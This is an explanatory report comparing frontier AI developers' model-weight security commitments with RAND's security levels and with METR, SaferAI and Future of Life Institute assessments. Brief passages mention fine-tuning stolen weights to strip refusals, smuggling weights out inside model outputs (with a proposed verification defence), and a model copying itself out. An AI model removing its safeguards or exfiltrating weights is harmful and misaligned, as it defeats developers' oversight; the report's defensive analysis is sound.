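# How AI developers' security tiers compare with the RAND security levels

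## What do the RAND security levels measure?

Companies that train the most capable AI models mostly keep them on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Several have published tiers of protection against model theft, with stricter tiers for more dangerous models, but each words its tiers differently. To compare them, analysts often ask which step each tier would reach on a five-step scale from RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation. A table that matches one scale to another is called a crosswalk. RAND's steps run from SL1 (security level 1), for keeping out amateurs, to SL5, for keeping out the highest-priority operations of the most capable governments.

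### What a thief would get

The RAND security levels concern the protection of a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training that determine what it can do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced the scale and focused on weights because they are the product of nearly everything expensive about building a model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In contrast, RAND estimated in 2024 that running a finished model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the layout of the network) and enough computing power to run it, and may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

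Theft also undoes the developer's other safeguards. While the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy. Whoever holds the copy can also train the model further, which is one way to remove refusals that the developer trained in. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a stolen weight file as "immediate, deployable capability" that needs no further research. Nobody can recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; the press reports behind that count concern Meta and the French developer Mistral.

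Developers make their promises about protecting model weights in frontier safety policies, which are published documents on how they will test their models for severe risks and guard against them. RAND's examples in 2024 were Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A typical policy sets a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer must provide stronger protection. A security tier is protection for the weights that the developer has given a name and a level, such as Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard.

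RAND observed that companies often defined their levels by the attackers a model should be safe from, but had not yet worked out concrete security plans to match. General cybersecurity frameworks were not much help, because they had moved towards letting each organisation set its own requirements. That is fine when a company risks only its own money, but RAND argued that when the public bears part of the risk, outsiders need to know what a company's measures amount to. It also argued that two competent security teams can have very different ideas of what "secure against" an attacker requires.

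### How RAND built the scale

Five of the report's six authors (Sella Nevo, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott, Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley) worked at RAND, and the sixth, Dan Lahav, worked at the company Pattern Labs. They read the security literature and interviewed 32 experts: six government security specialists, six from the information security industry, 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The largest group came from the companies that analysts now measure with the scale, which probably made the recommended measures more realistic. It could also have made them more lenient, but readers can't easily check this because RAND pooled the experts' views.

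The authors first sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access that an operation has. They then listed 38 attack vectors, which are distinct ways to get at weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
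- attacks specific to AI systems
- hard-to-get access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

The experts estimated how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed with each vector against an average technology company that has only standard protections. RAND expressed the estimates on a scale from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance) to 5 (more than 80 percent). Bribing an employee, for instance, scored 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5.

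RAND used these scores to sort defences into levels. A defence against an attack belongs at the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that attack, so defences against bribery start at SL3. Instead of relying on the rule alone, RAND went back to the experts repeatedly and adjusted the lists, partly because good security needs several layers in case one fails.

### The five levels

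Each security level describes protection against the attacker class with the same number. The table paraphrases RAND's definitions, and the resources it lists are rough upper limits for one operation.

| Level | Attackers | Resources of one operation | What a system at this level does |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1, amateurs: many hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who launch completely untargeted attacks | One person with some limited professional skill, several days, $1,000; no infrastructure or access beforehand | Likely thwarts amateur attempts |
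| SL2 | OC2, professional opportunists: many individual professional hackers, and capable groups when the attack is untargeted or low priority | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000; personal hacking infrastructure, no access beforehand | Likely thwarts most professional opportunistic efforts of moderate effort or without a specific target |
| SL3 | OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders: world-renowned criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; major infrastructure, no access beforehand. Or an insider with far less money and skill but significant access | Likely thwarts cybercrime syndicates or insider threats |
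| SL4 | OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions: many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and so on, one year, $10 million; vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover | Likely thwarts most such standard operations |
| SL5 | OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions: the handful that the most capable states prioritise most | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion; access and infrastructure that a state has built over decades | Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

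The steps between levels are not equal. The attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. RAND describes these classes as thresholds along a continuum. The level numbers only show order, so it makes little sense to average them or to call a tier "SL3.5".

State attackers take up two rows of the table, one for standard operations and one for top-priority operations. A state-level attacker is a government's hacking service, or a group working with its resources, that targets a company deliberately. RAND estimates that the most capable nations can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, while top-priority operations are rare. A developer that promises "protection against nation-states" could therefore mean SL4 or SL5, and the attacker's budget is a hundred times larger at SL5. Criminals and states also differ in more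 than budget. RAND gave some attacks, such as getting an agent hired by the target company, a score of 1 for every attacker below OC4. It counts eight such attacks in one place and "about a dozen" in another.

In the last column, the claim is also weaker at SL5 than at the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "likely" stops its attackers, while RAND says only that someone could plausibly claim an SL5 system does. RAND attaches no percentage to "likely" in any of the definitions.

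### A goal and a list of measures

A security level is a goal, so a system is at SL3 if it would probably stop OC3 attackers, however it does so. For each level, RAND also published a benchmark, a list of concrete measures that it estimates to be the minimum needed to meet the goal. The SL3 benchmark includes a software interface that makes the weights hard to copy, approval by more than one person for sensitive access, a programme against insider threats, tests by an elite outside team, and two independent layers of security. The SL4 benchmark has all of this plus, among other things, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers. The SL5 benchmark has eight layers and, except for production use, keeps the weights on a completely isolated network.

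A company can meet a security level's benchmark without achieving the level's goal. It might carry out every measure on the SL3 list and still keep a forgotten, less protected copy of the weights, which a thief could take. RAND stresses that extra effort against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap against another. A company with an unusual setup may also stop the same attackers with different measures, and RAND says its lists should inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. So when a developer writes that it will "meet SL3", it could be promising that these attackers will probably fail or that it will carry out the listed measures, and an auditor could tick off only the measures.

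Researchers who use the scale tend to blur the security of a whole system with the strength of a single defence. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who has seized the servers that run a model and smuggles the weights out inside ordinary-looking answers. They propose checking, on a separate trusted machine, whether the model would really have produced those answers. For a one-terabyte model with a thousand gigabytes of traffic a day, they estimate that this lengthens the theft from about one day to more than 200. They present the scheme as a way of moving from SL3 to SL4, but on RAND's definitions no single measure can do that, because SL4 covers every route to the weights. Rinberg and colleagues have a strong defence on one route, and they show that an SL4 system could use it.

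RAND called the benchmarks preliminary and expected to correct them over time. It wrote that the levels are "not meant to be used as a standard" and that the benchmarks are not a compliance regime. It also said that judging which real systems conform to a level is difficult and even controversial.

The experts largely agreed on the benchmark lists for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about details of the SL3 list, which some wanted slightly stricter and others slightly looser. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted on cutting the number of people who can reach the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. A developer whose measures match the SL2 list therefore meets a standard with a fairly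 solid consensus behind it, whereas the SL4 list is a compromise between people who disagreed about what works.

### How reachable the top levels are

RAND's urgent recommendations were mostly ordinary improvements, such as keeping all copies of the weights in a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and setting up insider threat programmes. In 2024, RAND judged that most of these were feasible within about a year and that frontier AI companies had not yet fully implemented them.

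SL4 requires much more. RAND no longer trusts software guarantees or general-purpose hardware for the most critical parts of a system, so a company may have to change how it sets up its data centres. One of the main SL4 measures is confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights even while the model is running. In mid-2024, RAND considered it achievable in the near term but not yet ready for production. RAND did not call SL4 impossible, but warned that it would involve larger sacrifices in productivity and convenience than any lower level.

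RAND wrote, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." This is because a model that serves customers has to send and receive large amounts of data over the internet, and RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products could defend such a system against a determined, capable state. It thought that developing and deploying the missing measures might take around five years and would likely require help from the national security community.

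Part of this may be out of date. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for facilities that only run finished models, and says that builders could start now with proven technologies. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and the paper recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. These uses are very different from a chatbot with a mass audience, so RAND's 2024 statement about SL5 is best read as a judgement on internet-connected commercial services at the time.

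### What a tier must state before anyone can match it

RAND's definitions imply a few things to look for in a developer's security tier. If the developer doesn't address one of them, an analyst comparing the tier with RAND's levels has to guess.

- The attacker. RAND's levels differ by who is trying to break in and with what resources, and a phrase like "sophisticated actors" could fit OC3, OC4 or OC5. Measures alone do not settle it either, since several levels share the same kinds of measure in weaker and stronger forms.
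- How the tier treats insiders, meaning employees, contractors and others with legitimate access who steal the weights or whom someone else uses to steal them. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2 altogether, while noting that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. It includes them from SL3 upwards.
- How likely the attacker is to fail. "Likely thwart", "make harder" and "reduce the risk of" are different promises. Repeated attempts matter too, as RAND points out about its feasibility scores. Suppose a system defeats 80 percent of operations of some kind. If five such operations come, independently of one another, the chance that all five fail is only about one in three.
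- Which copies of the weights the tier covers. RAND considered five settings: training, research, the developer's own internal use, public access through an interface, and copies that run at another organisation's site. A tier that covers only the servers behind the public product leaves the others open. The developer should also make clear that it means weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have built a separate scale for secret techniques and know-how, and they relabel the 2024 levels WSL1 to WSL5 (for weights) to keep the two apart. A company might sensibly aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on know-how.
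- When the tier must be in place. RAND's levels describe a system as it is, with no date attached. A tier is a promise that takes effect at some point, perhaps when a model reaches a capability threshold or perhaps only when the developer releases it. The weights exist from training onwards, so a developer that upgrades its security on release day has left them at a lower level for weeks or months.

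A developer's security tier might promise to stop organised crime groups but exempt some insiders, such as senior researchers with standing access to the weights. This promise goes beyond SL2, because a criminal group that spends months and up to a million dollars on one target is an OC3 attacker. It falls short of SL3, because RAND built that benchmark from the measures needed against both criminal groups and insiders, even though its phrase "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" could be read as a choice between them. RAND's own example of an insider is a senior member of the research team. An accurate comparison would record SL3 against outsiders and a lower level against insiders, because "SL3" alone would hide the exemption and "SL2" alone would leave out most of what the developer promised.

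The exemption may also weaken the promise to stop criminals. RAND's experts gave OC3 attackers a 60 to 80 percent chance of succeeding with bribery against an average company. The developer has to say whether its tier covers a theft in which a crime group pays an exempt researcher to copy the weights. If it doesn't, the tier does not really stop crime groups either. A developer that keeps out state hacking groups but exempts the same researchers still falls short of SL3, and therefore of SL4, because each of RAND's attacker classes includes the capabilities of those below it.

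## What do side-by-side studies of safety policies find about weight security?

To answer those questions about a developer's tier, a reader first has to find the relevant passage, which may be a single sentence in a long document. Common-elements studies gather these passages from many policies at once. The researchers collect the published policies, pick out the components that recur and define each one in a sentence or two. Then they record which policies contain each component and print the matching passages one after another, so readers can compare the companies' own words.

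The main series of side-by-side studies comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR has ties to the policies and companies it compares. It proposed the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, offers to help companies write them, and tests some of the same companies' models before release.

### METR's three editions

The first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* appeared in August 2024. It covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the only companies that METR then counted as having detailed public commitments. METR chose eight themes, including weight security, because all three policies shared them, and it quoted the companies under each theme.

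At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies of this sort and to explain how they would protect unreleased model weights. Four more joined later. By March 2025, twelve companies had a policy. The nine newcomers were Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic (an American start-up that builds coding models), Naver (a South Korean internet company), G42 (a technology group in Abu Dhabi) and Cohere (a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses). In its March 2025 edition, METR checked whether their policies had the components it had found in the first three. It also split the earlier theme of halting development and deployment into two components, for a total of nine.

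METR's December 2025 edition covers the same twelve companies, with newer versions of some policies. It also includes extracts from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53 alongside the companies' text.

| Component | Policies with it, March 2025 | Policies with it, December 2025 | Policies without it, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
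| Model weight security | 11 | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment mitigations (safeguards on how people use a model) | 11 | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
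| Accountability | 10 | 12 | none |
| Updating the policy over time | 12 | 12 | none |

Weight security is therefore one of the most common components, and only Naver's policy lacks it. The Seoul promise probably explains much of this, since companies that had agreed to write about protecting weights mostly did so. The count also leaves out companies that had published no policy. In December 2025, METR listed six that had made the Seoul promise but not yet published a safety framework, including Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published documents that METR did not count among the twelve. Of the twenty companies that made the promise, 11 had a policy in METR's count that covers weight security.

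Two of the less common policy components affect how much protection a commitment to secure weights provides. One is full capability elicitation, which means testing a model in ways that bring out everything it can do, for example by first training it to stop refusing requests. Reaching a capability threshold triggers stronger security, so a test that underestimates a model can leave its weights under the weaker protection. Only seven policies commit to full elicitation. The Magic, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA policies have a passage on weight security but none on elicitation.

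Conditions for halting development matter because, as METR explained in 2024, it is unsafe to keep training a model that is heading for dangerous abilities if poor security leaves its weights open to theft. Eight policies contain such conditions. The policies of Cohere, Amazon and xAI cover weight security but have no condition for halting development, so it is unclear whether these companies would stop training if their security fell behind. Only six companies, instead of eleven, have all three components: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

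### What "present" means

NVIDIA's policy counts as having weight security because of one sentence. When an undeployed model shows the capabilities of a frontier model, NVIDIA will at first limit access to the weights to essential staff and ensure that "rigorous security protocols" are in place. NVIDIA doesn't name an attacker, describe the protocols, or specify how long the restriction lasts. Apart from limiting access, the sentence doesn't address insiders.

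Anthropic's policy counts in exactly the same way. The passage that METR quotes from version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy takes up part of three pages. Anthropic sets the aim of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal the weights, and then lists the attackers it has in mind, among them organised cybercrime groups, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It also sets four criteria that it must satisfy to show that it has met the standard:

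- It must map the threats to the weights, using a recognised method such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques.
- It must align its controls with industry security frameworks and extend them where needed.
- It must plan audits, which it expects to include independent checks and attacks by expert outside testers.
- It must document how the model meets the same criteria on a partner's systems.

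This is specific enough that one can debate whether it amounts to SL3, but NVIDIA's sentence could describe almost any level of security above none.

xAI's policy also has only one sentence on protecting weights, but it claims that xAI's security is sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. An analyst can compare that attacker with the ones in RAND's levels. Cohere lists many controls, such as multifactor authentication and penetration testing, but doesn't state how strong an attacker they should stop. If "present" required a policy to name a type of attacker, or to adopt levels that imply one, then Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, G42, Microsoft and xAI would count, based on the passages METR quotes. That is six of the eleven, but not the same six as before.

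METR's definition of the component also became looser as the number of policies grew. In August 2024, METR defined it as outlines of "the levels of model weight security needed at different levels of AI capabilities". From March 2025, METR defined it as the measures a company will take to keep unauthorised people from the weights. The first three policies all had security levels that rose with a model's abilities. The passages from Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA do not set out such levels, so they would be hard to include under the 2024 definition. The December summary repeats METR's 2024 finding that developers commit to protecting weights against "increasingly sophisticated adversaries". Readers could easily apply this to all twelve companies, but METR found it in only three.

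The count can also stay the same when policies change. Both 2025 editions list the same eleven companies under weight security, though the text of some policies changed a good deal. In the 2024 edition, OpenAI listed measures that stronger security "might require", and by December 2025 it listed practices that it "will require" for models at its High threshold. By then, Google DeepMind had also replaced its own five levels, defined by measures, with levels that it describes as in line with RAND's. Both changes made the policies easier to compare, but the count would also have stayed at 11 if the changes had weakened them.

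METR did not find a passage on weight security in Naver's policy, but Naver may well guard its weights like any other trade secret. A passage in a policy is also no evidence that the company carries it out. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, cites a study of how far AI companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments. They did best on measures such as watermarking, which help people trace AI-generated content, and worst on the security of model weights, which nearly every policy mentions. Part of that poor result could reflect secrecy rather than neglect, because companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences.

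### Comparing without scores

METR doesn't score or rank the policies. It warns that some differ substantially from others and notes that including a policy in its list doesn't mean endorsing its content. It aims to make the policies easier for others to compare and criticize.

This approach lets a reader check METR's judgement against the quoted text and disagree with it, as with the stricter counts above. METR also doesn't have to decide how much weight to give a named attacker compared with, say, a plan for audits. And it avoids grading companies on questions they did not set out to answer. Cohere, for example, wrote its policy mainly about risks to its business customers, so a low mark for not mentioning foreign intelligence agencies would partly reflect the policy's different purpose. Not grading companies may also help METR keep working with them, though METR doesn't give this as a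 reason.

The easiest result to quote, that eleven of twelve policies include weight security, is also the least informative. It shows that the policies cover the same topic, not that they set the same standard. A policy with one sentence on weight security counts the same as one with several pages, so the count gives companies no reason to write more.

METR could have compared companies' policies with its own example framework, a sample text for companies that sets RAND's SL3 goals as the minimum for security, with stricter requirements for riskier models. But METR describes its example frameworks as illustrations, not recommendations, and it doesn't apply the SL3 minimum in its common-elements series. To do so, it would have had to decide which companies' tiers reach SL3, and many of the passages it quotes are too vague for that. A table of "yes", "no" and "can't tell" might still have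 been worthwhile, because it would have shown how many companies' tiers can't be compared with SL3.

### Comparisons by industry and government

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, and that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published in November 2024, draws on the Seoul commitments, member companies' policies and expert advice. The paper lists five components: identifying risks, setting thresholds, assessing models against them, mitigating risks, and governance. Weight security appears under mitigation, as an example of how a company might prevent the theft of a dangerous model. The paper doesn't define security levels or specify which attackers to defend against.

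The brief describes a "preliminary consensus among member firms" about how to structure a policy, so it is closer to an agreed outline than to a comparison. It also reflects the policies that existed when it was written. The Forum wrote that every existing framework committed the company to steps such as restricting development and deployment when safeguards are not ready. A year later, METR found no condition for halting development or deployment in Cohere's policy.

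The Frontier Model Forum's other publications don't appear to compare its members' weight security. *Foundational Security Practices* (July 2024) recommends general measures such as patching software, looking for signs of a break-in and controlling access to weights, but does not compare what members do. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers safeguards that members use or are researching, but explicitly leaves out organisational security. As of summer 2026, no title on the Forum's publications list announced such a comparison. The members are probably better placed than any outsider to write one, but they also have the most to lose from publishing weaknesses.

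In February 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), which summarises what companies, governments and researchers think makes an effective policy. The paper divides a policy into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance, and identifies emerging practices in each area. It offers advice on how to write a policy, and a company could use it as a checklist, whereas METR's tables show what each company has written.

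Two broader reviews agree with METR that the policies are similar in outline but differ in detail. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the policies vary in how they define risk tiers and how far their promised mitigations go. For example, some developers include deleting a model's weights as a response, which would prevent later theft, while others would only pause development. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises an Oxford comparison, which found that policies increasingly share a high-level structure but often differ in terminology and specificity.

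### How current the counts are

METR's December 2025 edition covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. It also covers xAI's finished policy instead of the draft METR used in March. METR had not published a newer edition by autumn 2026.

METR's counts describe the policies as they stood in December 2025, and companies have kept rewriting them since. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks. It refers to version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so the detailed passage that METR quotes comes from a version Anthropic has replaced. The excerpts for the other four companies may also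 be out of date. Anyone who uses METR's excerpts to work out a company's current tier needs to check them against the latest version.

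## How do independent ratings score security?

Four published ratings score companies, which METR does not do, and each includes security in some form. The raters read different documents and use different criteria, and security never counts for more than 12 percent of the total score. A company can therefore rank near the top with weak security scores or in the middle with strong ones.

### Marks for written policies

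*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the policies of the same twelve companies that METR compares. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (putting safeguards in place) and governance.

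A company gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion. One researcher first scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance, then two more checked that the scores were consistent across companies. The researchers read only the policies, not the companies' research papers or the reports published with each model. They took the policies at face value, so they scored "we will" higher than "we may consider".

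Totals run from 34 percent for Anthropic and 33 percent for OpenAI down to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18. The low numbers partly reflect the yardstick, which the authors call aspirational, since AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that took other industries decades. A company that copied the best provision from any of the twelve policies on every criterion would reach 54 percent. (The paper's abstract gives 51 percent, apparently because it uses a lower figure for one of the four dimensions.)

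Two groups of criteria cover security, both under the name "containment". Containment includes controls against theft and against a model copying itself out, whereas RAND's five classes of attacker are all people. The first group is about security goals. A company gets marks for setting a goal for each of its capability thresholds, half of them for goals in words and half for goals with numbers. The second group is about security measures, with 60 percent of the marks for describing them precisely and 40 percent for proving in advance that they would meet the goal. A strong outside check can replace both scores if it earns a higher mark, but none of the twelve policies has one that does.

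Security goals and security measures together make up about 6 percent of the total score. Security goals fall under risk analysis, which is a quarter of the total. Turning a company's risk tolerance into thresholds is 65 percent of risk analysis, thresholds for safeguards are 30 percent of that part, and security goals are 35 percent of the safeguard thresholds, or about 1.7 percent of the total. Security measures fall under risk treatment, which is another quarter. Putting safeguards in place is half of risk treatment, and security measures are 35 percent of that half, or about 4.4 percent of the total.

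- Security goals: 0.25 × 0.65 × 0.30 × 0.35 ≈ 1.7 percent of the total
- Security measures: 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.35 ≈ 4.4 percent of the total

Together they make up about 6.1 percent. The table's last column shows how many percentage points a company's total would rise with full marks on both.

| Company | Total | Goals in words | Goals with numbers | Measures | Gain from full marks on security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
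| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 3.8 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 10% | 0% | 40% | 4.2 |
| G42 | 24% | 90% | 0% | 34% | 3.8 |
| Meta | 21% | 75% | 0% | 10% | 5.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 3.9 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 50% | 0% | 49% | 3.5 |
| Amazon | 18% | 50% | 0% | 74% | 2.4 |
| xAI | 16% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 5.9 |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 25% | 0% | 30% | 4.6 |
| Magic | 11% | 50% | 0% | 6% | 5.4 |
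| Naver | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 |
| Cohere | 8% | 25% | 0% | 19% | 5.0 |

With perfect security marks, Anthropic's score would rise from 34 to about 38 percent. If Anthropic removed every passage that earned it marks on the security criteria, its score would fall to about 32 percent and it would still come second. The true effect would be a little larger, because Stelling and colleagues also give marks for security under a few other headings. For example, OpenAI gets 50 percent for outside checks on whether its safeguards keep working, mainly because of its security audits.

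Amazon scores highest on measures but ranks in the middle overall. Its policy has nearly three pages on security infrastructure, names specific encryption standards, and says Amazon verifies some of its controls with formal methods (mathematical proofs about how a system behaves). Microsoft ranks second on measures. Anthropic and OpenAI each get 40 percent because they describe only some of their measures in detail. Anthropic details its ASL-2 measures but gives only broad outcomes for ASL-3, and OpenAI details the measures for its High threshold but not those for Critical.

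The companies rank differently on security goals. Google DeepMind has the highest average across the two columns because it refers to RAND's levels and gives reasons for each. G42 has the highest mark for goals in words. One of its levels requires that theft be "highly unlikely" to succeed, whether the thief is state-sponsored, an organised crime group or a terrorist. OpenAI gets only 10 percent because it does not state what would count as sufficient security. Like RAND, the ratings separate goals from measures. Measures carry about two and a half times as much weight, so a company gains more from a detailed list of controls than from naming the attackers that the controls should stop.

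Some individual marks are hard to interpret. Meta gets 75 percent for stating goals in words, the same as Google DeepMind. But the example from Meta's policy, that only a small number of experts will have access to a model at its Critical level, is a measure rather than a goal, and it doesn't specify which attackers Meta expects to keep out. NVIDIA gets 50 percent for precisely described measures, the same as Anthropic, although METR's case for counting NVIDIA was a single sentence. Stelling and colleagues may have credited controls that NVIDIA describes elsewhere in its policy. They also give Google DeepMind 50 percent for goals with numbers because it cites RAND, although RAND's numbers describe the attacker's resources, not the chance that an attack fails.

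### What SaferAI says about its own scores

The first of three limits that Stelling and colleagues list is that a policy may not match what a company does. A company with strong protection and a short policy will score too low, and one with a detailed policy and poor follow-through will score too high. Their example of poor follow-through is xAI, which committed to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without a report on its testing. They argue that the criteria cover things a company ought to document in public anyway. This is reasonable for goals, outside audits and who makes decisions, but less so for detailed security measures, because a full public description of a company's defences could help attackers.

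The ratings also assess whether a company has made a commitment, not how good that commitment is. A company could score well with thresholds so high that it never has to act, or with auditors who lack the skill or independence to find problems. Finally, reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25 or 50 percent. The authors publish the quotes they relied on, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can check the marks.

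SaferAI also helped to write G42's policy, which the paper discloses in its footnotes. G42 came third, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Even if the scorers were unbiased, a policy written with SaferAI's help is likely to do well on criteria that reflect SaferAI's views on risk management. G42's lead on security goals has little effect on its rank. If it had scored 50 percent on them instead of 90, its total would be about a third of a percentage point lower. Its governance score matters much more. G42 got 38 percent on governance against a median of 20, and with the median score its total would be between 19 and 20 percent, slightly behind Google DeepMind.

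Like METR, SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, because version 3 came out in February 2026, after the assessment ended. SaferAI also publishes ratings online, which the Future of Life Institute says were last updated in July 2026, so the ratings in the paper may be out of date.

### Letter grades from an expert panel

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Staff collect the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains and publish it in grading sheets. The evidence includes company documents, press reports, benchmark results and answers to a survey that five of the nine companies returned.

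Seven outside reviewers then give each company a letter grade per domain, though not every reviewer grades every domain. Most are machine learning professors or governance experts, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. None of their biographies in the Index includes a background in information security. Each grade corresponds to a number, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains.

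Anthropic has the best overall score at 2.66, followed by OpenAI at 2.28, Google DeepMind at 2.01 and Meta at 1.32. The remaining five score below 1: the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, the French developer Mistral, and xAI.

None of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators is specifically about protecting model weights. The institute explains that it can't assess "cybersecurity investments to protect model weights" because companies rarely disclose them. It looks instead at how companies test for cyber risks from their models. Readers could easily confuse the two in a table of results, but a company can test carefully whether its model helps people hack others while its own servers are poorly defended. Thirty-five of the indicators carry over from the Winter 2025 edition, and the two new ones cover major safety incidents and military use.

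The security of model weights does affect the grades, through the Safety Frameworks domain. The domain's four indicators follow SaferAI's four dimensions, and SaferAI supplied the evidence behind its own ratings, but the panel did the grading. The risk treatment indicator covers controlling access to models, preventing misuse, and giving positive evidence of safety. If a reviewer counted everything equally, access control would make up 1/6 × 1/4 × 1/3 of the overall grade, or about 1.4 percent. That is 0.06 points, compared with Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI. But the institute leaves the weighting within each domain to reviewers, who could count security much more heavily or ignore it.

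The grading sheets for this domain contain very uneven information about security. At the top of the section on mitigations, the staff print the relevant passage of the EU's code of practice, under which a company that signs should state which attackers its security is meant to stop. They then summarise each company's policy:

- For Google DeepMind, the sheet matches each of its thresholds with a RAND-based level between SL2 and SL4. It notes that Google DeepMind refers to RAND's goals and principles and not its benchmarks.
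- For Anthropic, it states that the company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, without explaining there which attackers ASL-3 is for.
- For OpenAI, it lists "security controls" among the safeguards that its High threshold requires, with no detail.
- For Meta and xAI, the entries on mitigation describe things like refusals, filters and monitoring. They don't mention protecting weights.
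- For the Chinese developers, none of which has published a policy, it cites an industry commitment to encrypt operational data and control access to it. The commitment is about data and does not mention weights.
- For Mistral, which hasn't published a policy either, it cites the Seoul promise on protecting unreleased weights.

A reviewer who relied on the sheets alone could tell which attackers Google DeepMind has in mind, but not which ones Anthropic or OpenAI have in mind. The sheets link to the full policies. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the panel's views on this domain mentions weight security once, to credit Google DeepMind for a sound mapping to RAND's levels. Google DeepMind still gets a C, behind Anthropic's B- and OpenAI's C+. The reviewers wrote much more about who has the authority to stop a release and about companies weakening their promises to pause, and those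 issues probably decided the grades.

### A score for stopping the strongest states

Zach Stein-Perlman announced a new version of AI Lab Watch, his safety scorecard, in May 2025. The one-person project rates seven companies on what they publicly do about extreme risks, such as losing control of an AI system. Its seven weighted categories include assessing a model's dangers (27 percent) and research that helps others with safety (14 percent).

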